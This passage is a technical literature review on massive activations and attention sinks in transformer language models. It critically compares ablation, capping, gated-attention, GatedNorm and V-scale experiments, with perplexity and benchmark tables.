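| Llama-3-8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

In Llama-3-8B, five rows of this block matter far more than thousands of others. Oh and colleagues infer that pre-training concentrates on the massive weights, but their experiment covers only one layer. A more modest reading is that this block mainly produces the spike, and that other layers can compensate for most of what else it does. Even that is doubtful in the 70-billion-parameter model, where performance fell by more than 20 points when the other rows were removed.

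Models outside the Llama family vary in how they respond to removal. Mixtral-8x7B declined considerably after losing 50 massive rows but did not break down completely. Among the Phi-3 models, the effect differs by size, which Oh and colleagues tentatively link to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. That would make sense, because dropout discourages a network from depending on any one part.

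Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only some of them. In the layer that produces the spike, Mixtral sends the start marker almost entirely to one expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of crucial experts from such models sharply lowers output quality, especially in mathematics.

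### The same test on seventeen models

Mingjie Sun and colleagues based their claim about language models on two models from one family. Owen and colleagues applied the same method to eighteen models and found massive activations in all but OLMo-2-7B. These are the WikiText perplexities for the other seventeen, with the start marker included:

| Model | Intact | Massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
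| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
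| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

When massive activations are removed, six of the seventeen models collapse, three become at least ten times worse, and eight change by 11% or less. By this test, the claim that massive activations are always indispensable to a finished model is wrong. Replacing the activations with their mean values changes WikiText perplexity by no more than about 0.02 in any of the models, so the finding that massive activations are nearly constant generalises.

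"Barely reacted" needs qualifying. The 11% rise in Gemma-2-9B's perplexity is a real loss of quality, about the same as the difference between LLaMA2-13B and the much smaller LLaMA2-7B in the first table. Gemma-3-1B's perplexity rises by only 4% on WikiText but by 27% on PG-19, a collection of books. The Phi-2 result is weak evidence because the intact model's perplexity is already twice that of GPT-2, an older and much less capable model. This is probably because Owen and colleagues used texts of 4,096 tokens, while Microsoft built Phi-2 for 2,048.

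Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models collapse. Size doesn't predict it, since Gemma-3-4B does far worse than both a smaller and a larger Gemma-3 model. Models with older, ungated feed-forward blocks mostly survive, but so do Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, whose blocks are gated. The best pattern they found is that models tend to collapse if their spikes appear abruptly, stay level and vanish abruptly across the layers, while Falcon-2-11B, whose spikes grow in several steps, is hardly affected. Gemma-7B collapses without fitting this pattern.

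Omitting the start marker also removes the massive activations from Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, without any direct edit to the activations. The models then predict text badly. Gemma-2-9B's perplexity is 123 without the marker, far worse than the 7.09 after zeroing the massive activations. The missing marker may do damage unrelated to massive activations, or the massive activations may grow back after zeroing but never form without the marker.

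### What the damage from zeroing consists of

Researchers often study a neural network by switching off one part and observing the effect, a method called ablation. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, argue that ablation harms the model both by removing whatever the part had computed about the input and by giving later layers values unlike those they normally receive.

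In experiments on Mistral-7B, the effect of removing values depended heavily on what replaced them. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. When a random half of the values its attention heads pass on were replaced, it scored 51% with each value set to its most common level, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with values taken from random inputs.

Zeroing massive activations could harm a model by removing information about the text or by giving later layers unfamiliar input. Replacing them with their mean also removes any information they carry about the text, but does not reduce performance. Almost all the damage from zeroing must therefore come from the unfamiliar input. Neither Pochinkov's group nor Mingjie Sun's draws this conclusion, but it follows from combining their work.

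Zero is far outside the usual range of these massive activations. Most of the values that Pochinkov and colleagues studied are centred on zero, so replacing them with zero is a mild change. In contrast, LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, which puts zero 18 standard deviations from the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, zero is 88 standard deviations from the mean.

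The worst perplexities in Owen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. A model that assigned equal probability to every token would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for LLaMA2 and about 256,000 for Gemma. Gemma-7B reaches 2.8 × 10²⁴. Missing information can make a model's predictions uninformative, but a perplexity this high requires the model to put most of its probability on wrong tokens and far less on the correct ones than a uniform guess would.

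Normalisation makes this worse. The example is again the first token of LLaMA2-7B, with spikes of 2,622 and 1,547, and we assume as before that the other 4,094 entries are all 0.2 in magnitude. The last column shows the effect of zeroing two ordinary entries instead, as in the control.

| | Intact | Two spikes zeroed | Two ordinary entries zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 47.6 | 0.20 | 47.6 |
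| Spikes after RMSNorm | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0 and 0 | 55.1 and 32.5 |
| Other entries after RMSNorm | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.004 |

Zeroing two entries makes the other 4,094 about 238 times larger. The vector that reaches the next block is as long as before but almost perpendicular to the original (cosine similarity 0.004), so the intervention in effect replaces the block's entire input at that token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues don't consider this effect in their zeroing test.

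The control matches the number of entries changed but not the size of the change. Zeroing the two spikes moves the hidden state by about 3,044, while zeroing two ordinary entries moves it by about 0.28. The control therefore shows that not every small edit breaks the model, but it doesn't test whether an equally large edit elsewhere would do the same harm.

A better test would zero the spikes but keep dividing by the old root mean square of 47.6, so that the ordinary entries stayed at 0.004. If the model still collapsed, it would need the content of the spike channels. If it kept working, the damage from ordinary removal would come from the enlargement of the other entries. Neither Mingjie Sun and colleagues nor Owen and colleagues ran this test.

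The damage from removing massive activations must spread through attention. The test alters LLaMA2-7B's hidden states at only one or two positions in a text of 4,096 tokens, yet predictions fail throughout the text. Only attention moves information between positions, so predictions at later positions must fail because of the information attention carries from the altered positions. This supports the account in which massive activations matter because of the keys and values they create.

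None of this shows that transformers need massive activations. Suppose a tiny classifier computes a score $s$ from its input and answers "yes" when $s + 5$ is above zero. Deleting the 5 after training makes the classifier wrong on every input with a score between −5 and 0. But if it had been trained without the constant, the weights behind $s$ might have learned different values that did the same job. The same is true of almost any important bias in a finished network. Mingjie Sun and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 with explicit attention biases, and it performed equally well without massive activations.

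### Why a harmless zeroing is ambiguous too

Mingjie Sun et al. and Owen et al. both zero massive activations only at the layer where they first appear. If later blocks add to the spike, most of it may come back, so these tests don't establish that Falcon-2-11B and OPT-6.7B don't depend on their massive activations.

Suppose that a model of width 4,096 builds a spike of 900 in three steps of 300, and that someone zeroes it after the first step. If the other two steps still happen, the spike reaches 600. RMSNorm scales both 900 and 600 to about 64. Ordinary entries of 0.2 would become 0.021 instead of 0.014. This difference would barely affect later blocks, so the model would appear not to need the spike.

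This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits several results. Owen and colleagues list OPT and Phi-2 as models whose massive activations build up gradually, and Falcon-2-11B gains its spikes in steps. All three survive zeroing. The explanation also fits the weaker rise that Shi and colleagues saw in Qwen3-4B without its main source of massive activations. However, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B also have spikes that grow with depth, and zeroing damages both models badly, so gradual growth doesn't guarantee survival.

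Zeroing the spike channels after every layer would settle the matter, as would recording how large they are a few layers after the intervention. Until someone runs either test on the eight models that survived, we know that they tolerate a brief interruption, but not whether they could do without massive activations altogether.

### Do massive activations protect against attacks?

Fahradyan and colleagues claim that massive activations have a use that the earlier removal studies missed. They link these activations to adversarial robustness, a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes a tiny change to the input to fool it.

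Fahradyan and colleagues start their argument with networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input sum is negative and passes the sum on when it is positive. As long as no neuron crosses from one side to the other, the network is a linear function. Their measure, "local complexity", is the number of these crossing points close to a given input. A low count means that a small change to the input is unlikely to switch any neuron, so the output should change smoothly.

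A massive activation can keep neurons away from their crossing points. If one entry of the input is huge and a neuron gives it a reasonable weight, that product dominates the sum and keeps it far from zero. Their theorem makes this precise. Let entry $k$ be the huge one, and let neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ have weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$. No change to the input of length $\delta$ or less can switch any neuron if

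$$x_k > \max_{\ell,i}\ \frac{(1+\alpha)^{\ell-1}\,\delta\,\lVert w_i\rVert + |b_i|}{|w_{i,k}| - \eta\,\lVert w_{i,-k}\rVert}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the neuron's weight on entry $k$, $w_{i,-k}$ holds its other weights, and $\alpha$ is the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly entry $k$ must dominate. At every layer, the vector of all other entries must be shorter than $\eta$ times the size of entry $k$. Every neuron must also satisfy $|w_{i,k}| > \eta\lVert w_{i,-k}\rVert$, so that the weights don't cancel this dominance.

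These assumptions are demanding. The required size can grow exponentially with depth. With $\alpha = 1$, the term containing $\delta$ is 2,048 times larger at layer 12 than at layer 1. In LLaMA2-7B's first token, the second spike is 59% as large as the first, so $\eta$ would have to exceed 0.59. Every neuron would then need a weight on one dimension that is more than 0.59 times the length of the vector formed by its other 4,095 weights. Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also leaves out attention and normalisation. Leaving out normalisation matters a great deal for transformers, because RMSNorm limits the size of each entry before a block uses it.

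To test for causation, the largest activations in three trained models were set to zero, and the modified models were then attacked. "Consistency" is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
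| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Local complexity rises in all three models, as the theory predicts. The evidence about robustness is weaker, because ordinary accuracy also falls. Fahradyan and colleagues therefore chose to measure consistency, which doesn't depend on the prediction being correct. But consistency could fall simply because a damaged model often gives several answers similar probabilities, so a small perturbation can change which one ranks first.

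A more convincing control would damage Pythia-160M in some other way until its accuracy also fell to 21%, and then compare consistency. Zeroing random entries can't do this, because they are small and removing them hardly affects the model. The intact Pythia-160M also keeps only 6.6% of its predictions under attack, so it had little robustness to lose.

The study also uses the term "massive activations" more broadly than Mingjie Sun and colleagues do. In Pythia and the small GPT, Fahradyan and colleagues find large entries at all tokens, so they are more like residual sinks. Large entries at every token could help protect every prediction. LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only one or two tokens, and Fahradyan and colleagues leave open whether such models gain any robustness from them.

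### Weakening the sink without breaking the model

Shi and colleagues report that models can improve when attention depends a little less on the spike token. Their method, WeMask, changes that token's input to the attention blocks without changing the residual stream. In the layers after the massive activation appears, it sets to zero the input dimensions where the RMSNorm before attention has its largest learned weights.

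WeMask doesn't require retraining. Shi and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B after ordinary fine-tuning and, in separate runs, fine-tuned the model with the mask on. They did not try it in pre-training. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Share of dimensions masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask on during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.43% | 64.43% |
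| 10% | 64.91% | 64.92% |
| 70% | 64.63% | 64.88% |
| 100% | 37.89% | 62.24% |

The gains are small. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, masking 10% of dimensions without retraining raised accuracy from 86.69% to 87.54%, or ten more correct answers out of 1,172. The largest improvement was on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. After safety training, the score rose from 66.2% to 74.0% with 70% of dimensions masked. But on Llama-3.1-8B, masking without retraining slightly lowered all five scores that Shi and colleagues report, so their claim of consistent improvement is too strong.

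WeMask weakens attention sinks without eliminating them, and it probably leaves the massive activations mostly intact. When Shi and colleagues instead masked the dimensions with the largest activations in Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 29.1%, close to chance. So this model also depends on attention having access to its largest activations. WeMask can mask 70% of the dimensions without harm, which suggests that the spike channels are among the 30% with the smallest learned weights. Its success is therefore not evidence that a finished model can work without massive activations.

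Shi and colleagues also tried adding gated attention during fine-tuning. This method multiplies the attention output by a learned, input-dependent factor. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 49.5%, compared with 53.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that adding gates this late disrupts what the model has already learned.

The most direct test of dependence is in the bottom row of the table, where every dimension is masked and the attention blocks read only zeros from the spike token. Adding this mask to the finished model cuts average accuracy to 37.89%, much as zeroing does in LLaMA2. Fine-tuning with the same mask restores accuracy to 62.24%, about two points below normal. Fine-tuning is short compared with pre-training, so most of the apparent dependence in this model came from how the other weights had adjusted.

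The recovery isn't complete. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model fine-tuned with the full mask scored 14.6% instead of 20.3%. Part of that loss may come from the test procedure, because Shi and colleagues masked many layers during training but only one when they tested mathematics.

The full mask also does not remove every possible sink. Qwen3 computes keys and values without bias terms, so a vector of zeros gives a key and a value of zero. Every head can still put surplus attention on that token, which has a fixed score of zero and adds nothing to the head's output. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to do without the constant vector while still leaving it somewhere to put unneeded attention.

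## The view that they keep training stable

Fine-tuning repairs most of the damage when attention loses access to the spike token, but it starts from weights that were pre-trained with massive activations present. A stronger claim is that pre-training would go wrong without them. This claim has two versions. Qiu and colleagues, a group led by Alibaba's Qwen team, treat massive activations as one case of a general mechanism for scaling down other values. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that a very large hidden state protects training from gradients that accumulate at the sink token.

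### One large entry as a volume control

Qiu and colleagues propose "outlier-driven rescaling", the hypothesis that outliers matter because they rescale the values around them, while contributing almost nothing directly. The hypothesis covers both attention sinks, which act through softmax, and large entries in the hidden state, which act through RMSNorm.

For example, a hidden state might have four entries, three of them equal to 1. RMSNorm's learned weights are 1 for those three and 0.004 for the fourth.

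| Fourth entry before | Root mean square | Other three after | Fourth entry after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 4.58 | 0.22 | 0.008 |

Raising the fourth entry from 1 to 9 cuts the other three to 22% of their size after normalisation, while the fourth, because of its tiny learned weight, hardly reaches the next block. An earlier block can therefore shrink the next block's entire input for this token by changing a single number. The tiny weight is necessary because, if all the weights were 1, RMSNorm would always return a vector of the same length, and the outlier could change only the relative sizes of its entries.

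Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole hidden state, $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest learned weight, and $\epsilon$ the outlier's learned weight as a fraction of $\lambda_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{rms}(\text{output}) \le \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}$$

which falls as the outlier grows. In the last row of the table $r$ is 0.98, and the bound gives 0.19.

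In a 24.6-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained, dimension 304 is large at nearly every token, and its RMSNorm weight drops as low as 0.004 while most others stay near 1. This is what one would expect if the dimension served only to enlarge RMSNorm's divisor.

But dimension 304 is a residual sink, and massive activations fit the hypothesis less directly. A spike is useful to attention because it survives normalisation as a constant vector, from which each head computes the sink's key. In Qiu and colleagues' account, the rescaling happens one step later, in softmax. The spike creates a sink that takes most of a head's attention, and the head's output shrinks because the sink token's value vector is small. The hypothesis therefore covers two routes to rescaling, and evidence for the RMSNorm route doesn't automatically support the softmax one.

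### Capping activations during training

If training relies on outliers, preventing them should make training worse. Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with two billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0043. The unmodified model finished with a largest activation of about 6,000 and a loss of 1.964 (loss is the logarithm of perplexity). They then trained the same model but replaced any entry of the residual stream above a cap with the cap itself.

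With a cap of 10 or 100, training diverged early. With a cap of 1,000, it finished, but the loss spiked often and ended at 1.970. The 0.006 difference in loss means perplexity was about 0.6% higher.

This is the most direct evidence that a standard transformer needs large activations to train, and it is much stronger than any evidence from zeroing activations in a finished model. However, Qiu and colleagues list the capped models at only one learning rate, 0.0043. When models with Dynamic Tanh in place of normalisation diverged at that rate, they tried four lower or similar rates and reported the best result. A model capped at 100 might also train at a lower rate.

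An ordinary clipping function also has a slope of zero above its threshold, so an entry that exceeds the cap passes no gradient back to the weights that produced it. The cap applies to every token and every dimension, so it clips residual sinks along with massive activations. Divergence under a cap of 100 therefore doesn't show which of the two the model was missing.

### Gated attention

A more informative test gives the model another way to do the same job. If heads use the sink token to reduce their own output, then a direct way of reducing it should make the sink unnecessary. Gated attention provides one. Let $Y$ be the output of the attention heads before the final projection, and $X$ the normalised hidden states that the block reads. The gated output is

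$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

where $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which returns values between 0 and 1. A head with nothing useful to add at some token can set its gate there to 0.05, and this has about the same effect as sending 95% of its attention to a token with a value near zero.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared about 30 variants of this idea, placing the gate after the queries, the keys, the values, the heads' output or the final projection. The gate on the heads' output worked best. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, it lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. A version with one gate value per head reached 5.792 with 1.6 million extra parameters. Adding 400 million parameters in extra experts instead lowered perplexity only to 5.964. The average share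 of attention going to the first token across layers fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with gating.

Gating also made training steadier, removing most of the loss spikes in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Further experiments in the 2025 paper looked for the point at which training fails, using higher learning rates and a deeper, 48-layer model with the same number of parameters.

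| Training tokens | Peak learning rate | Perplexity, ordinary attention | Perplexity, gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 0.004 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 400 billion | 0.008 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 1 trillion | 0.008 | diverged | 7.078 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that massive activations keep training stable. Models that are free to form sinks and massive activations break down at learning rates that gated models handle easily, so any stabilising effect of massive activations is weaker than that of a gate.

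Normalising each block's output before adding it to the residual stream also helps at high learning rates. At a rate of 0.008, it brought the ungated model down from 9.195 to 7.407. Qiu and colleagues gave two reasons in 2025 for the gate's benefit. One is that the gate puts a non-linear step between the value and output matrices, which would otherwise collapse into a single linear map. That would improve a model even if it had no sinks.

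In the comparison most directly relevant to massive activations, Shangwen Sun and colleagues added gates to their seven-billion-parameter model and varied the gates' input. "Sink ratio" is the share of heads that have a sink.

| Gate | What it depends on | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| one per channel | current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
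| one per head | current hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| one per token | current hidden state | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| one per channel | nothing (fixed after training) | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| one per channel or head, by position | position in the text | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| by token | the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

A gate removes the spikes only if it can respond to the current hidden state. Gates that are fixed, or that depend only on position or on the token's embedding, halve the largest activation and leave most sinks in place. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are a form of implicit gating, which a model learns when it has no explicit gate. A single gate per token can't close one head while leaving another open, so sinks remain in 31.2% of heads, but the largest activation still falls to 316.

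This experiment measured final quality and provides less evidence about stability. Its learning rate was 0.0003, about a fourteenth of the rate in the capping experiments, so it didn't test the models under the kind of conditions that made the capped ones diverge.

### Caps and gates together

Qiu and colleagues did apply that strain in 2026, by capping models with and without gated attention. These are the final losses:

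| | No cap | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1.964 | 1.970 | diverged | diverged |
| Gated attention | 1.957 | 1.958 | – | 1.960 |

With a gate, even a cap of 10 raises the loss by only 0.003, and the capped model still ends with a lower loss than the ordinary model with no cap. Training may therefore need some way for a head to reduce its own output, which massive activations provide, but not the activations themselves.

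A change to the feed-forward block gives the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues replaced SiLU with a plain sigmoid, which can't exceed 1 and so makes huge outputs harder to produce. With ordinary attention, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300 and the loss rose by 0.011. With gated attention, the sigmoid version was 0.002 better than the SiLU version. The handicap disappeared once the model had less use for outliers. (Qiu and colleagues report one loss per configuration, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 may be no more than run-to-run variation.)

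The capping results also have a more mundane explanation. Gated models tolerate higher learning rates, so they may withstand any kind of disruption better, including capped activations. To test this, one could cap activations in a model stabilised by a lower learning rate, or by another method that doesn't let heads reduce their own output. If that model also converged with a cap of 10, the case for a specific missing function would be much weaker.

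### Moving the rescaling elsewhere

Gated attention reduced the largest activation in the two-billion-parameter model only from 6,000 to 2,800, a far smaller drop than Shangwen Sun and colleagues found. Qiu and colleagues say the remaining large activations are mainly residual sinks, and they designed two replacements for them.

PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number before RMSNorm as well as after it:

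$$\mathrm{PreAffineRMSNorm}(x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda_1 \odot x)$$

If $\lambda_1$ is 7 in some dimension, an entry of 100 in the residual stream acts like an entry of 700 when RMSNorm computes its divisor. In one trained model, dimension 1326 has a $\lambda_1$ of 7.19 and an ordinary RMSNorm weight of only 0.06, so the model amplifies this dimension before the division and suppresses it afterwards. Adding PreAffine to the gated two-billion-parameter model cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. The outlier still exists, but it now appears inside the normalisation step and comes partly from a fixed parameter.

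GatedNorm removes the need for an outlier by adding a gate after each normalisation. With $y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, it computes

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y$$

where swish is another name for SiLU. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the vector to 16 numbers and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands it again, which keeps the gate cheap. It adds 3.7 million parameters, or about 0.2% of the model (the paper prints 2%), and about 5% to the running time. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The learned RMSNorm weights changed as well. In a larger model with GatedNorm the most extreme one was 0.73, compared with 0.004 in the baseline, so the model no longer had a dimension that it needed to silence after use.

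The gains carried over to bigger models. In a 24-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 500 billion tokens, the average score over eleven benchmarks was 52.71 with gated attention alone, 52.99 with PreAffine added and 54.79 with GatedNorm added. About two fifths of GatedNorm's gain came from one mathematics test, MATH, where the score rose from 53.92 to 62.70.

These gains seem to come from scaling each dimension separately, not from the absence of outliers. Qiu and colleagues also tried a GatedNorm with one gate value for the whole vector instead of one per dimension. It reduced residual sinks about as much, but it performed close to the baseline. The outliers shrink once the model has any other way to rescale, even when performance barely changes.

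Nearly all of these tests start from models with gated attention, where massive activations are already weak. They provide good evidence about residual sinks but little about the enormous entries at one or two tokens. Qiu and colleagues also state that they did not investigate why training needs rescaling.

### Gradients that collect at the sink

Chen and colleagues offer a reason, at least for sink tokens. They start by asking why models grow spikes into the thousands if the exact size of a spike hardly matters to the next block.

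Their answer lies in the backward pass, the half of each training step that works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. These sensitivities are the gradients, and they travel back along the connections that carried values forward. In the forward pass, token $t$ receives the value vector of token $s$ multiplied by the attention weight $a_{ts}$. In the backward pass, the same weight multiplies the gradient that token $t$ returns. If $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, then

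$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

A token that many later tokens attend to therefore collects gradients from all of them. Chen and colleagues call it a "gradient sink". Suppose that 1,000 tokens each give the first token half of their attention. If their gradients were identical, the first token's value would receive 500 times a single token's gradient. If the gradients were independent and random, they would mostly cancel, and the total would be only about 16 times as large as a single token's gradient. Real gradients lie in between. Chen and colleagues' theorem about the size of this effect assumes that the later tokens have the same average gradient.

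Their measurements don't depend on it. They compared the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31 tokens, at the point where attention reads its normalised input. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average, both in models they trained themselves and in four public ones, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the excess came through the value vectors, and a smaller part through the keys.

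Before this gradient can reach earlier layers, it has to pass back through RMSNorm, where size matters again. If $x$ is the hidden state, $y$ its normalised version and $\gamma$ the vector of learned weights, then

$$\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert \le \frac{\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\, \lVert \nabla_y \mathcal{L} \rVert$$

where $\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty$ is the largest learned weight in magnitude. The larger the hidden state, the less a small change to it can alter the normalised result, and the smaller the gradient that comes back. In the running LLaMA2-7B example, the first token's root mean square is 47.6 with its two spikes and 0.2 without them, so the spikes lower this ceiling by a factor of about 238.

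The residual connection carries the rest of the gradient past the block unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that in most layers, adding the attention block's contribution left the gradient at the first token about the same size, even where the block had amplified that contribution enormously. Normalisation had shrunk the amplified contribution before it was added.

### Testing the account with V-scale

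If massive activations grow in response to these gradients, weakening the gradients should leave the model with less reason to grow them. Chen and colleagues built a modification called V-scale to test this. It multiplies each value vector $v$ by a factor that depends on its length:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\, v$$

The learned constant $C$ starts at the typical squared length of a value vector. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. The gradient passing back through this step shrinks to between 1% and 3% of its size when $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a hundredth of $C$, but hardly changes when $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is ten times $C$.

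In a 300-million-parameter model, V-scale cut the typical gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks remained strong and became slightly stronger in some layers, while the first token's hidden state became much smaller. The billion-parameter model behaved the same way.

V-scale also shortens the sink's value vector in the forward pass, which could itself have caused the change. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 300-million-parameter model in which the forward pass used the original $v$ and only the backward pass behaved as if V-scale were present. The massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained. This is the best evidence for the account, because the model computes the same function of its weights as one without V-scale and differs only in how it learns.

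V-scale costs little in performance. These are results for the billion-parameter model, which trained on 26 billion tokens:

| Test | Ordinary | V-scale |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 22.84 | 22.83 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 15.27 | 15.91 |
| PIQA accuracy | 72.52% | 71.49% |
| WinoGrande accuracy | 54.22% | 53.28% |
| BoolQ accuracy | 51.38% | 56.27% |
| Average accuracy on ten tests | 51.62% | 52.23% |

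The slightly better average is not reliable evidence of improvement, because four fifths of the gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the ordinary model does little better than chance. The gain was more consistent in finding one of several similar facts in a long text, where the score rose from 65.0% to 71.6% at 2,048 tokens.

The backward-only control does not rule out another explanation. Early layers learn to build the spike from gradients that reach them through the first token, and V-scale weakens some of those gradients. The spike may stay small because the training signal for building it is weaker, not because less protection is needed. Distinguishing these explanations would require preventing massive activations while leaving the gradient sink unchanged, then checking whether training becomes unstable.

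Qiu and colleagues' caps come close to that experiment, although neither group makes the connection. Their two-billion-parameter model has hidden states with 2,048 entries. A single entry of 6,000 gives a root mean square of about 133, and a cap of 100 reduces this to about 2.2. If the other entries are around 0.2, as in LLaMA2-7B, the normalised vector barely changes (the cosine similarity is 0.996), so the next block receives almost the same input as before. However, the root mean square also divides the gradient, and it is now 60 times smaller. The forward pass alone therefore does not easily explain the divergence at a cap of 100, whereas the gradient account predicts trouble of this kind. This inference depends on the assumed value of 0.2, and the cap's effect on residual sinks could still be the real cause.

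Gated attention fits both explanations. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, point out that a gate on a head's output also multiplies the gradient during the backward pass. Since the gate is never above 1, it reduces the gradient that each later token sends to the sink, if the gradients from later layers are unchanged. They measured this reduction at the first token's values in a gated model. Gating thus reduces both the need to shrink heads' outputs through a sink and the gradient to be absorbed there, so its success can't show which purpose massive activations served.

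### The whole token or one channel

The bound contains the root mean square of the whole hidden state and gives no single entry a special role. McClendon and colleagues checked whether real gradients behave this way. In their 51-million-parameter model, they removed the large channels of the sink token one at a time and measured the token's root mean square and the gradient. If the gradient is inversely proportional to the root mean square, their product should stay constant. The product was 0.94 when they removed the massive activation and between 0.89 and 0.95 when they removed other large channels. Removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%.

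They also enlarged parts of the hidden state and let training continue. In one run they scaled up the massive activation alone, and in another the 16 largest channels together, by amounts that raised the token's total size equally. Training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second, which again suggests that the total size mattered rather than the particular channel.

In that model the massive activation is the largest of many sizeable entries, because the model is small and was trained only briefly. In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, the massive activations supply practically all of the first token's size, so the same rule makes them matter a great deal. Removing just the larger of the token's two spikes would roughly halve its root mean square, from 47.6 to 24.2.

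The check also reveals a gap in the gradient account. Multiplying all 4,096 entries by 238 would reduce the gradient as much as two huge spikes do, and would leave the normalised vector unchanged. Protection from gradients can therefore explain why the sink token's hidden state is large, but not why nearly all of its size is in two entries. That concentration must have another cause, such as the few feed-forward weights that write the spikes, or the constant key that attention gets from them. The bound also doesn't explain why the growth stops. McClendon and colleagues note that it sets a minimum size for a given level of protection but no maximum. In their experiments, weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights during training, held the size down.

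## The view that they are a by-product of architecture and optimiser

If a design change removes a model's massive activations and the model trains just as well, training may never have needed them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They attribute massive activations to the pre-norm design, which lets very large values build up in the residual stream, and conclude that a model uses these activations but "does not strictly require" them. Other researchers attribute them to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Their account may explain why almost all of the size of a token with massive activations is in one or two entries, which protection from gradients could not explain.

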